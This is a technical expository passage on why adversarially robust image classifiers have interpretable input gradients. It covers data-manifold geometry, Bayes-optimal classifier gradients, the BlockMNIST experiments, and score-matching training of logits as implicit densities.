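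Melamed and colleagues studied two remedies, neither of which uses perturbed images. One is to start from smaller random weights. The other is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks the normal parts by a constant factor at every step, just as it shrank $b$. When they tried smaller initial weights in a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, the decision boundary moved away from the data in normal directions and hardly at all in tangent ones.

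Weight decay is not one of the robust objectives, but the effect of the gradient-norm penalty is easy to derive in the same network. Write $\hat w_i$ for the normal part of $w_i$. At a training image on the subspace, the gradient's normal part is $g_n = \sum u_i \hat w_i$, summed over the active neurons. Neither the output at that image nor the list of active neurons depends on $\hat w_i$, so the classification loss exerts no pull on it. For a single training image, a step of size $s$ on $\lambda\|g\|^2$ changes each active $\hat w_i$ by $-2s\lambda u_i g_n$. Since $u_i^2 = 1/m$, the normal part of the gradient becomes

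$$\Big(1 - 2s\lambda\,\frac{k}{m}\Big)\, g_n .$$

With $s$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1 and half the neurons active, its length is multiplied by 0.99 at each step and is below 2% of its initial value after 400 steps. The trade-off argument holds exactly here because the normal weights don't affect how the classifier labels clean images.

That separation depends on the subspace being flat. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image can be tangent at another, so the loss at the second image may preserve a weight that the penalty at the first image would remove. Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem even for ordinary training.

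### Fragile directions that ordinary training creates

Practitioners routinely use weight decay, which should remove gradient noise left over from the initial weights, but their networks still have noisy gradients. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed in *Feature Purification* that this happens because ordinary training can also build up fragile directions of its own.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, each image is a sum of about $k$ features from a much larger dictionary of $d$ perpendicular features, possibly with noise added. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features present. They proved that after ordinary training of a two-layer network, many neurons have each learned one feature almost purely, plus a "dense mixture" containing a tiny amount of all the others. The mixture accumulates because every training step moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average,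 which includes the weighted sum of all features.

The mixture barely responds to real images because each contains few features, but a perturbation can contain all the features at once. Allen-Zhu and Li present their theorem for $k = d^{0.36}$, which is about 28 when $d$ = 10,000. Ignoring constants, the mixture's response to a clean image of length 1 is then about $k/d$ = 0.0028. Its response to a perturbation of length 1 along the mixture is about $k/\sqrt d$ = 0.28, a hundred times as large.

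The network is therefore nearly perfect on clean images but wrong on nearly all images with a small perturbation, even with weight decay, unlimited data and extremely long training. Adversarial training makes it robust while barely changing its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that adversarial training mostly purifies features that ordinary training has already found. They saw signs of this in deeper networks too. A ResNet-34 trained normally on CIFAR-10 scored above 80% on clean images and 0% under attack. With adversarial training, it scored above 65% on clean images and above 42% under attack. The hidden weights stayed similar, and the perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained network looked more like real images.

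This model has no single low-dimensional surface, but the result still fits the off-manifold account. Without noise, each image lies in a flat piece spanned by its own $k$ features. The other $d-k$ features are normal to that piece, so nearly all of the dense mixture is normal to it too. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training to approximate a robust function whose gradient contains only features present in the image, which makes the gradient tangent to the piece. Their theorem guarantees robustness and a small change in the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches this exact function. It also assumes that the output weights are fixed, that the neurons' thresholds rise on a preset schedule, and that adversarial training starts from a normally trained network.

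If the model is right, the trade-off argument needs correcting, because fitting the labels weakly favours some sensitivity normal to the data manifold. A robust objective therefore has to outweigh this effect, and the normal component can't be assumed to decay on its own.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, concluded instead that adversarial training does more than purify features. Their images consist of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many more contain a weak one that looks almost like noise. They proved that a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the weak features under ordinary training, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the learning of the strong ones.

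The weak features also occur in real images, so sensitivity to them isn't obviously off-manifold. If real networks behave this way, robust training flattens some tangent directions along with the normal ones. The trade-off argument can allow for this, because a weak feature needs a larger weight than a strong one to change the output by the same amount, and a larger weight produces a larger gradient. But the outcome would then depend on each feature's strength as well as on whether it lies on the manifold.

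### Dimples in the decision boundary

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that ordinary training first brings the decision boundary very close to the image manifold and roughly parallel to it. Training then bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The dimples can be shallow because the output changes steeply in the direction normal to the manifold, but adversarial training makes them deeper.

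A function of two coordinates shows how flattening a classifier off the manifold changes its gradient. Let $f = \sin t - n/D$, where $t$ runs along the manifold and $n$ away from it. The decision boundary, where $f = 0$, is the wave $n = D \sin t$, with dimples of depth $D$. On the manifold the output is $\sin t$ for any $D$, so deepening the dimples changes no prediction for a clean image. Where the output's slope along the manifold is 1, the off-manifold fraction is $1/(1+D^2)$, which falls from 0.99 at $D = 0.1$ to 0.01 at $D = 10$ as the gradient turns towards the manifold.

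Shamir and colleagues supported the model with experiments and intuition but did not prove it. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, consistent with the two phases they proposed. Attacks confined to an estimated manifold needed much larger perturbations than attacks off it, and they changed images in recognisable ways. For example, one attack shortened a plane's wings, making it more like a bird. Their account of adversarial training is more speculative, and assumes that all adversarial examples lie straight off the manifold and at the same distance from their images.

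They also believed that networks develop steep normal gradients because these make training easier. The later theorem by Melamed and colleagues supports the claim that the gradients are steep, but not this explanation. When the data lie on a flat subspace and the output weights are fixed, the weight components normal to the subspace stay at their initial values rather than growing to help training.

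The model predicts that adversarial training loses some accuracy, because deeper dimples force the boundary into sharper turns. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that, with two classes, ideal robust classifiers stay within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the most accurate possible classifier, or of order $\varepsilon$ if that classifier is regular enough. A small adversarial budget can therefore leave the decisions on real images almost intact. The theorem only limits where the boundary lies, and classifiers with the same boundary can have many different gradients.

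### Where the flatness holds

Robust objectives measure sensitivity only at or near training images. In the two-layer network, the gradient-norm penalty can be zero in normal directions even if the normal weights are not, as long as the normal weights of the active neurons cancel at every training image. A new image that activates a different set of neurons could still have a large normal gradient. Weight decay avoids this because it shrinks the weights themselves. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient sizes differ strikingly between training and test images, and suggested that away from the training set networks may revert to gradients like those they had at initialisation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that adversarial training in balls around the data uses samples inefficiently.

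Another problem is that finite perturbations don't split into normal and tangent parts as neatly as gradients do. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) constructed a case in which no purely normal or purely tangent perturbation causes an error, but some perturbations that combine the two do.

The flatness probably doesn't extend far from the manifold either. A classifier that was perfectly flat in normal directions would give an image the same label after any amount of noise in those directions, so it would assign an enormous set of inputs to each class. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the more robust a network is, the lower the dimension of the set of inputs it assigns to a concept.

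## What the gradient of an ideal classifier contains

It is hard to prove that robust training makes a realistic network's gradient tangent to the data manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues also studied the gradient of a perfect classifier, which they expected robust networks to resemble. This Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the image, so its gradient follows from the rules of probability and does not depend on the network or training method.

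### The difference between class scores

By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image removes $p(y)$, which doesn't depend on $x$:

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x) .$$

The density of all images is a sum over classes, $p(x) = \sum_j p(j)\,p(x \mid j)$. Differentiating its logarithm gives an average of the class scores, in which class $j$ has weight $p(j)\,p(x \mid j)/p(x) = p(j \mid x)$. With $s_j$ for the score of class $j$, the gradient is

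$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = s_y - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, s_j = \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,(s_y - s_j) .$$

The last step works because the probabilities sum to one. Any term shared by all the class scores cancels in each difference. For two classes, the formula reduces to $1 - p(y \mid x)$ times the difference between the two scores, so the classifier's confidence affects the gradient's length but not its direction.

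Suppose the images of two classes scatter with variance 1 around the averages (2, 1) and (0, 1). At the image (1, 3), the scores are (1, −2) and (−1, −2). Both have −2 as their second entry because the second pixel is 2 brighter than the average for either class. The image is equally far from both averages, so each class has probability 0.5, and the gradient for the first class is 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0). The second pixel's entry is zero in the gradient, although it is the larger in magnitude in both scores, because it is the same for both classes and cancels.

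An ideal classifier's gradient therefore shows what would make an image more like one class than the others, which isn't the same as making it more typical. *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) credits Ho and Salimans with noticing that this difference in scores can replace a classifier's gradient when steering an image generator. Ganz and colleagues did the reverse and used the formula to train classifiers. Their diffusion-based targets were differences between a class-conditional and an unconditional score. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 55% of test images correctly under Euclidean attacks of size 0.5, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 61% for one adversarially trained against such attacks.

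### Signal and distractor

Srinivas and colleagues used the cancellation to make a claim about the signal and the distractor. For example, if every species of bird appears in front of the same range of backgrounds, the bird is the signal and the background is the distractor.

Their definition uses a mask $m(x)$ that marks each pixel of the image as signal (1) or distractor (0). The mask marks as few pixels as possible as signal, while ensuring that the distractor has the same distribution in every class. Theorem 2 states that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold, meaning they are tangent to the data manifold and zero on the distractor.

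The proof first takes the class scores to be tangent to the data manifold "by definition", because the class distributions define the manifold. The classifier's gradient is a weighted sum of these scores, so it is tangent too. The proof then takes the distractor part of the score to be the same vector $d(x)$ for every class, because the distractor is independent of the label. The gradient on the distractor pixels is therefore $d(x) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, d(x) = 0$.

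Srinivas and colleagues acknowledged that some datasets have no useful mask. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is predictive and the background is blank, so the images contain no distractor. In a dataset with many diverse classes, such as one that mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, the background also helps predict the class. In such cases the signal is the entire image, and they wouldn't expect even an ideal classifier's gradient to highlight a particular region.

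ImageNet, with its thousand classes, presumably belongs to the second kind. Robust ImageNet networks still have recognisable gradients, so masks can't fully explain them.

### Distractors that help a classifier

The second step of the proof has a gap. The density of the signal pixels $s$ and distractor pixels $d$ given the class $y$ factors as $p(s, d \mid y) = p(d \mid y)\, p(s \mid d, y)$. The first factor is the same for every class, as the definition requires. But the second can change with $d$ in a way that depends on the class, in which case the class scores differ on the distractor pixels. The step is valid if signal and distractor are independent within each class, which the definition doesn't require.

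Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed a counterexample in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. It resembles the earlier case in which the best linear model subtracts a pure-noise feature from an informative one, but here the noises in the two features only have a correlation of $c$. The second feature is pure noise and has the same distribution in both classes, so it is the distractor by definition. The Bayes-optimal classifier still has a gradient proportional to $(1, -c\,s_1/s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noises. For the variances in their plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 gives about (1, −1.01), so just over half of the gradient's squared length comes from a feature that is independent of the label.

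Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Photographs could easily contain suppressors too. A white wall behind a bird may carry no information about the species on its own, but its tint shows the colour of the light, which helps in judging the colour of the feathers. An ideal classifier would therefore respond to changes in the wall.

Wilming and colleagues consider a gradient that highlights a suppressor misleading, because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. One could reply that the gradient should highlight the suppressor because the classifier uses it. Under either view, the example is evidence against the idea that an ideal gradient highlights only the object.

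Part of the theorem would hold if the distractor were defined as a direction instead of a set of pixels. With identical noises, the features are $z + \eta$ and $\eta$ for a label $z$. A change in the noise moves the data along (1, 1), a change in the label moves them along (1, 0), and the ideal gradient is proportional to (1, −1). The gradient is perpendicular to the noise direction, so the classifier ignores the distractor under this definition. Srinivas and colleagues mentioned decompositions into subspaces as a more general approach but left them to future work. Even so, the gradient is 45 degrees away from the direction in which the classes differ. A person looking at it would see a filter for detecting the class, which need not look like the class.

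### Which way scores point near a manifold

The first step of the proof, that class scores are tangent to the manifold, is false in general. Srinivas and colleagues worked with data blurred by noise, and the score of such data mostly points back towards the manifold.

This is easiest to see for data on a straight line in a plane. Let $t$ be the position along the line and $r$ the distance from it, and blur the data with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The blurred density is the product of a density $q(t)$ along the line and a Gaussian across it, so its logarithm is $\log q(t) - r^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and the score is

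$$\Big(\frac{q'(t)}{q(t)},\; -\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\Big) .$$

The noise typically moves a point about $\sigma$ away from the line, where the normal part of the score has length $1/\sigma$. The tangent part stays bounded as the noise shrinks. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 along the line, then at $t = 1$ and $r = \sigma = 0.1$ the tangent part is about −0.25 and the normal part is −10, so the off-manifold fraction is above 0.999.

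Images have many more normal directions. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has 128 dimensions, as estimated, then 2,944 directions are normal to it. A noisy image therefore typically lies about $54\sigma$ from the manifold, and the normal part of its score has a length of about $54/\sigma$.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. As the noise goes to zero, the score at a point near, but not on, a smooth, closed manifold points directly at the nearest point of the manifold, and the ratio of its tangent part to its normal part vanishes. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) gives the same scaling as the line example, with a normal part of order $1/\sigma$ and a bounded tangent part.

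Stanczuk and colleagues used this to measure a manifold's dimension. They added slight noise to an image many times, computed a trained diffusion model's score at each noisy copy, and counted the directions in which the scores had almost no component, which are the tangent directions. For 10- and 50-dimensional spheres in 100-dimensional space, the method estimated 11 and 51 dimensions. Its success shows that the scores of trained diffusion models, not just theoretical scores, point mainly perpendicular to the manifold.

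At a point exactly on a straight line, $r = 0$ and the score is tangent. On a curve, the score can have a normal part even at a point exactly on it. For example, if the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the score at the circle has no tangent part, because no position is more likely than another. For small noise, it has a normal part of about 1/2 towards the centre, because more of the circle lies on that side.

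### One manifold or several

Theorem 2 could still be right about tangency, because what matters is the difference between class scores. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expanded the log-density of blurred data near a manifold:

$$\log p_\sigma(x) = -\frac{\operatorname{dist}(x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log p(\pi(x)) + H(x) + \text{constant} + \text{small terms} .$$

Here $\operatorname{dist}(x)$ is the distance to the manifold, $\pi(x)$ is the nearest point on it, $p$ is the density along the manifold, and $H(x)$ depends on the manifold's curvature. Li and colleagues used the expansion to argue that generative models learn where the manifold is long before they learn how the data are distributed along it.

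If two classes occupy the same manifold with different densities, the distance and curvature terms in the expansion are identical, so they cancel in the classifier. This leaves $\log p_1(\pi(x)) - \log p_2(\pi(x))$ and some small terms. The difference depends only on the nearest point of the manifold, so it doesn't change as $x$ moves straight away from it. As long as the small terms also have small gradients, the ideal gradient on the manifold is tangent. The scores of the two classes don't have to be tangent themselves, as long as they have the same normal part.

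*TCFG* (2025), a method for steering image generators, relies on a similar assumption. It treats the components that the conditional and unconditional scores share as normal to the manifold, and the components that differ as tangential.

The cancellation fails if the classes lie on different manifolds. Suppose the classes occupy parallel lines a distance $h$ apart. At height $r$ above the first line, the normal parts of the scores are $-r/\sigma^2$ and $(h-r)/\sigma^2$, which differ by $h/\sigma^2$ at every height. With $h = 1$, the difference is 4 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100 for $\sigma = 0.1$. If the data have the same density along both lines, the tangent parts cancel and the ideal gradient is perpendicular to both lines. Its off-manifold fraction is 1, so by Theorem 1 the ideal classifier isn't off-manifold robust at all.

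The same reasoning works for curved manifolds, as long as each class has a single nearest image to $x$. To leading order, the score of class $j$ is $(\pi_j(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, where $\pi_j(x)$ is that nearest image. In the difference, $x$ cancels:

$$s_1 - s_2 \approx \frac{\pi_1(x) - \pi_2(x)}{\sigma^2} .$$

So the gradient points from the nearest image of one class to the nearest image of the other. For an image on the second manifold, $\pi_2(x)$ is the image itself, and the gradient points straight to the nearest image of the first class. Ganz and colleagues tested this direction as one of their training targets, using the nearest neighbour among a limited set of images from the target class. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 42% of images correctly under the same Euclidean attack, less than with the diffusion-based target but far more than an ordinary network.

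The evidence favours separate manifolds. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) argues that image datasets often lie on several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarises those findings as suggesting that images of one class share a region of pixel space that is disconnected from the regions of other classes. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Such estimates are uncertain, but if the dimensions do differ, the two digits can't lie on the same manifold.

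The size of the gap also matters. With a gap of 0.01 and $\sigma$ = 0.5, the normal part of the difference is only 0.04, so the result is nearly the same as if the classes shared a manifold. The gap is probably larger for most pairs of classes, because turning a cat into even the most similar dog takes a visible change.

Separate manifolds are a problem for Theorem 2, but not necessarily for the idea that ideal gradients make sense to people. People would probably recognise the direction from an image to the nearest image of another class, even if it is normal to the image's own manifold. This counts against Bordt and colleagues' view that a gradient must be tangent to be meaningful. An ideal gradient also wouldn't look like static, because the separation between two classes determines one direction among thousands of normal ones, whereas random components left over from a network's initial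 weights would spread over all of them.

Whether such a gradient counts as off-manifold also depends on how one estimates the manifold. An autoencoder trained on all classes at once may learn a single surface that connects them, and the direction from one class to another could then be tangent to that surface.

### Experiments with a known distractor

Nobody knows exactly which pixels in an ordinary photograph carry information about the label. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) therefore introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the location of this information is known. Each image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The order of the blocks is random.

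Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. But the logit gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The result held for a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network, for other pairs of digits, and for all ten digits at once.

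Shah and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks respond to the pattern because other images have a digit in that position, and called this feature leakage. To test it, they trained ordinary networks on images that always had the digit on top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit and left out the pattern. They also ruled out random initial weights as the main cause on four standard datasets, because the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them.

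Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image did not stop the leakage. When Shah and colleagues tried this on ordinary networks with three noise levels, the maps still highlighted the pattern. So a sharper map from averaging does not show that the network ignores distractors.

A simplified version of the dataset allows a comparison with the ideal classifier. Each input has ten entries, all zero except one of the first five, chosen at random, which is +1 or −1 according to the class. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide ordinary network with one hidden layer can end up with a gradient that is equally large on all of the first five entries and zero on the last five. In their experiment, an ordinary network had this kind of gradient, while the gradient of a network trained adversarially against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.35 clearly highlighted the nonzero entry.

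For each input, the mask of Srinivas and colleagues would keep only the non-zero entry, so Theorem 2 predicts that the ideal gradient is zero on the other nine. The nearest-image formula gives a different answer. Take the input with +1 in the first position. Moving that +1 to −1 is a step of length 2, but inputs with a −1 in one of the next four positions are only $\sqrt 2$ away. Those four are equally close, so their average takes the place of the nearest image. For small noise, the difference of scores is then proportional to

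$$(1,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) .$$

The ideal classifier also puts part of its gradient on entries that are zero in this input. They hold a fifth of the gradient's squared length, less than in the ordinary network. More blur increases this share, and at $\sigma$ = 0.5 each of the four entries rises from 25% to 28% of the first. Theorem 2 is right about the last five entries, which never carry information, but wrong about the four that carry it in other inputs.

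The robust network seems to leak less than this ideal classifier, so in this case adversarial training does more than bring a network closer to it. Part of the reason may be that $\ell_\infty$ training favors sparse gradients, which Lunk and colleagues proved for similar networks. In BlockMNIST itself, the ideal gradient is probably close to zero on the pattern. The 0 nearest to an image with a 1 on top most likely also has its digit on top, because swapping the digit and the pattern would change both blocks.

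Shah and colleagues also tested natural images. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever the networks were trained on under about 40% of the pixels. For three other architectures at 20% of the pixels, the first network's accuracy minus the second's was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with gradients from ordinary networks, and about 15 points with gradients from adversarially trained ones. The test assumes that retrained networks rely on the same features as the original, but its results agree with those on BlockMNIST.

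Srinivas and colleagues adapted BlockMNIST to test their hypothesis that robust networks are flat in directions off the signal manifold. They replaced the pattern with the letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit, and trained one ResNet-18 normally and another adversarially. They then added noise to only the digit or only the letter and compared how much the output changed. Both networks were less sensitive to noise on the letter, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

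This supports the idea that robust networks ignore distractors, but it can't show whether the signal manifold matters separately from the data manifold. The letter is identical in every image, so any small change to it moves the image off the data manifold, and flatness off the data manifold would produce the same result. The fixed pattern in BlockMNIST has the same limitation. A better test would use a letter whose shape varies from image to image, independently of the digit. Changing the letter's shape would then move the image along the data manifold, and only a network that ignores distractors should be insensitive to that change.

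## Reading logits as log-densities and their gradients as scores

The rules of probability determine the gradient of an ideal classifier's log-probabilities. But many gradient maps show the gradient of a single logit, and those rules don't determine what a logit should be. Srinivas and Fleuret addressed this by reading each logit as a log-density. Their explanation of structured gradient maps depends on how that density arises and how training affects it.

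### A density built from logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, defined a joint density of images and labels from the logits of any classifier:

$$p_\theta(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z} .$$

Here $Z$ sums over all classes and integrates over all possible images. Dividing by the sum over classes cancels $Z$ and gives back the softmax probabilities, so the definition changes none of the classifier's predictions. The sum over classes is itself a density of images without labels, the marginal density:

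$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_y e^{f_y(x)} .$$

Its logarithm is $\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$, the log-sum-exp of the logits, minus a constant. Within class $y$ the density is proportional to $e^{f_y(x)}$, and the constant of proportionality disappears on differentiating:

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(x \mid y) = \nabla f_y(x) .$$

A logit gradient is therefore always the class-conditional score of some density, which Srinivas and Fleuret call the implicit density. Nothing so far requires that density to be related to the distribution of photographs.

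Under this definition, changing an image step by step to raise a logit moves it towards a peak of the implicit density. Adding the right amount of noise at each step turns this procedure into Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a density. If the implicit density were close to the true one, the resulting images should look like members of the class.

### Which gradients survive a shift

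Cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. With $C$ classes, the probabilities fix $C-1$ functions of the image and leave one, $g(x)$, free. Adding $g$ to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but it shifts every logit gradient by $\nabla g$, which is why Srinivas and Fleuret object to interpreting logit gradients. If the logits are read as log-densities, it also adds $g$ to the marginal log-density, up to a constant. The logits of a classifier with perfect class probabilities can therefore define any marginal density.

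The two classes from the previous section scatter with variance 1 around the averages (2, 1) and (0, 1). If they are equally common, the logits $f_1 = 2x_1 - 2$ and $f_2 = 0$ give the true probabilities. The table lists gradients for these logits and for two shifted versions at the image (1, 3), where both probabilities are 0.5.

| Function added to both logits | Gradient of $f_1$ | Gradient of $f_2$ | Gradient of log-sum-exp | Gradient of $\log p_1$ |
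|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $5x_2$ | (2, 5) | (0, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 0) |
| $-\tfrac12\lVert x-(0,1)\rVert^2$ | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (1, 0) |

All three classifiers make the same predictions on every image, but only the last has logit gradients equal to the true class scores. The second's logit gradients have a large entry for a pixel that doesn't affect the decision. The gradient of $\log p_1$ is the same for all three, and so is the loss gradient, which is its negative. The difference between the two logit gradients is also the same, (2, 0).

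Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied such a shift to VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels. Heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the top left corner, whether the target class was a football or a maze, while those computed from the probabilities didn't change. Further training would not undo the shift, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added term is zero.

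So if the logit gradients of real networks are informative, the cross-entropy loss isn't the direct reason. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) makes the same point about image features in general, noting that training doesn't push the network to relate them to a shift of the logits. In adversarial training, the cross-entropy loss on a perturbed image doesn't depend on $g$ either. If adversarial training determines $g$, it must do so indirectly, as the energy account proposes.

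The free function also can't explain the contrast that Tsipras and colleagues found between ordinary and robust networks, because they plotted loss gradients, which are the same whatever the free function is. Matching every class density would make these gradients correct, but it is enough for the differences between class scores to be right.

### Accurate probabilities with inaccurate gradients

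Gradients that don't change when the logits are shifted can still be wrong in an accurate classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret noted that the loss can also have small, rapid fluctuations that barely change its value but greatly change its gradient.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) proved in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* that, for almost any classification problem with uncertain labels, there are classifiers whose probabilities converge to the true ones while their gradients do not. In a 50-dimensional example, they multiplied the true probability by a ripple of frequency $n$ and amplitude $1/n$. Raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 reduced the excess cross-entropy from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With an amplitude of $1/\sqrt n$, the excess cross-entropy still fell while the gradient error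 rose from about 4 to 300.

They also proved a positive result for data blurred with noise. If the classifier's first and second derivatives obey the same limits as those of the true probabilities, an excess cross-entropy of $\varepsilon^2$ implies a squared gradient error of order $d\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. They cautioned that typical deep networks may not meet all the conditions.

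This suggests that robust training plays a simpler role. It limits how steep a classifier can be, which rules out the ripples that can make gradients inaccurate even when probabilities are accurate. On this view, a robust network's loss gradient could look sensible even if its implicit density were nothing like the data distribution. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is stronger, and they tested it by changing the implicit density.

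### Score matching

Their tool was score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005 to fit densities without knowing $Z$. If $s_\theta$ is the model's score and $s$ the true score, the aim is to minimise

$$J = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\|s_\theta(x) - s(x)\|^2$$

on average over real data. The true score is unknown, but an integration by parts removes it. Expanding the square gives $\tfrac12\|s_\theta\|^2 - s_\theta^\top s + \tfrac12\|s\|^2$, and the last term doesn't depend on the model. Since $s = \nabla p/p$, the average of the middle term over the data is

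$$-\int s_\theta^\top \nabla p \, dx = \int p \; \nabla\!\cdot s_\theta \, dx ,$$

as long as $p\,s_\theta$ vanishes at the edges of the space. The divergence of a gradient is the trace of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian $H$), so

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr} H + \tfrac12\|s_\theta\|^2\Big] + \text{constant} .$$

For class $i$, $s_\theta$ is the logit gradient $\nabla f_i$ and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $f_i$. Fitting a density therefore means controlling the slope and curvature of a logit at the training images.

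Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 4, and the logit is $f = -ax^2/2$. The second derivative is $-a$ and the squared gradient averages $4a^2$, so the objective is $-a + 2a^2$. It is smallest at $a = 1/4$, which is one over the true variance. The trace term, $-a$, decreases as the peak at the data gets sharper, and the gradient term, $2a^2$, keeps the peak from becoming too sharp. A gradient-norm penalty has only the gradient term, so minimizing it alone would give $a = 0$, a completely flat density.

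The trace is expensive to compute because the Hessian of a CIFAR image has over nine million entries. The usual shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, averages $v^\top H v$ over random Gaussian vectors $v$, and needs two backward passes through the network for each vector. Srinivas and Fleuret found a cheaper one. In a second-order Taylor expansion of $f_i(x+v) - f_i(x)$, the linear term averages to zero over noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which leaves

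$$\operatorname{tr} H \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_v\big[f_i(x+v) - f_i(x)\big] .$$

This takes one extra forward pass and no backward pass. But with a single noise vector, the linear term doesn't cancel and adds a variance of $4\|\nabla f_i\|^2/\sigma^2$. For a gradient of length 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is a standard deviation of 20. A larger $\sigma$ reduces the variance but makes the Taylor expansion less accurate. Srinivas and Fleuret expected the variance to stay manageable because score matching also shrinks the gradient.

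The objective is also unstable with a finite number of images because the model can put an ever sharper spike on each one, which sends the trace to minus infinity. Adding noise to the images, a common remedy, didn't help in this case, so Srinivas and Fleuret added a small penalty on the squared trace. Sharp features also complicate the theory. *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching* (2025) bounds the error for this objective by assuming limits on higher derivatives of the score, but known training methods control only the first.

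### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. One used cross-entropy alone, and another added score matching. A third used "anti-score-matching", which raises the trace up to a threshold of 1,000 and so pushes the implicit density away from the data. The fourth penalized the gradient norm of the correct class's logit. All four used a smooth activation function because score matching requires non-zero second derivatives.

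To test the implicit densities, they started from random inputs and followed the gradient of a class's logit. A separately trained classifier then labelled the resulting inputs, and the GAN-test score is the percentage it assigned to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on test images (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| With score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
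| With anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| With gradient-norm penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were smoother and less grainy.

A second test measured the ratio of a noisy image's density to the original's. This ratio is $e^{f_i(x+\eta) - f_i(x)}$ for noise $\eta$, because the unknown $Z$ cancels. The ordinary network assigned noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its implicit density is a badly wrong model of photographs. Anti-score-matching made this worse, while score matching and the gradient-norm penalty improved it. For weak noise, however, the average of $f_i(x+\eta) - f_i(x)$ is the trace estimate multiplied by $\sigma^2/2$, so the test largely confirms that training moved the trace in the intended direction.

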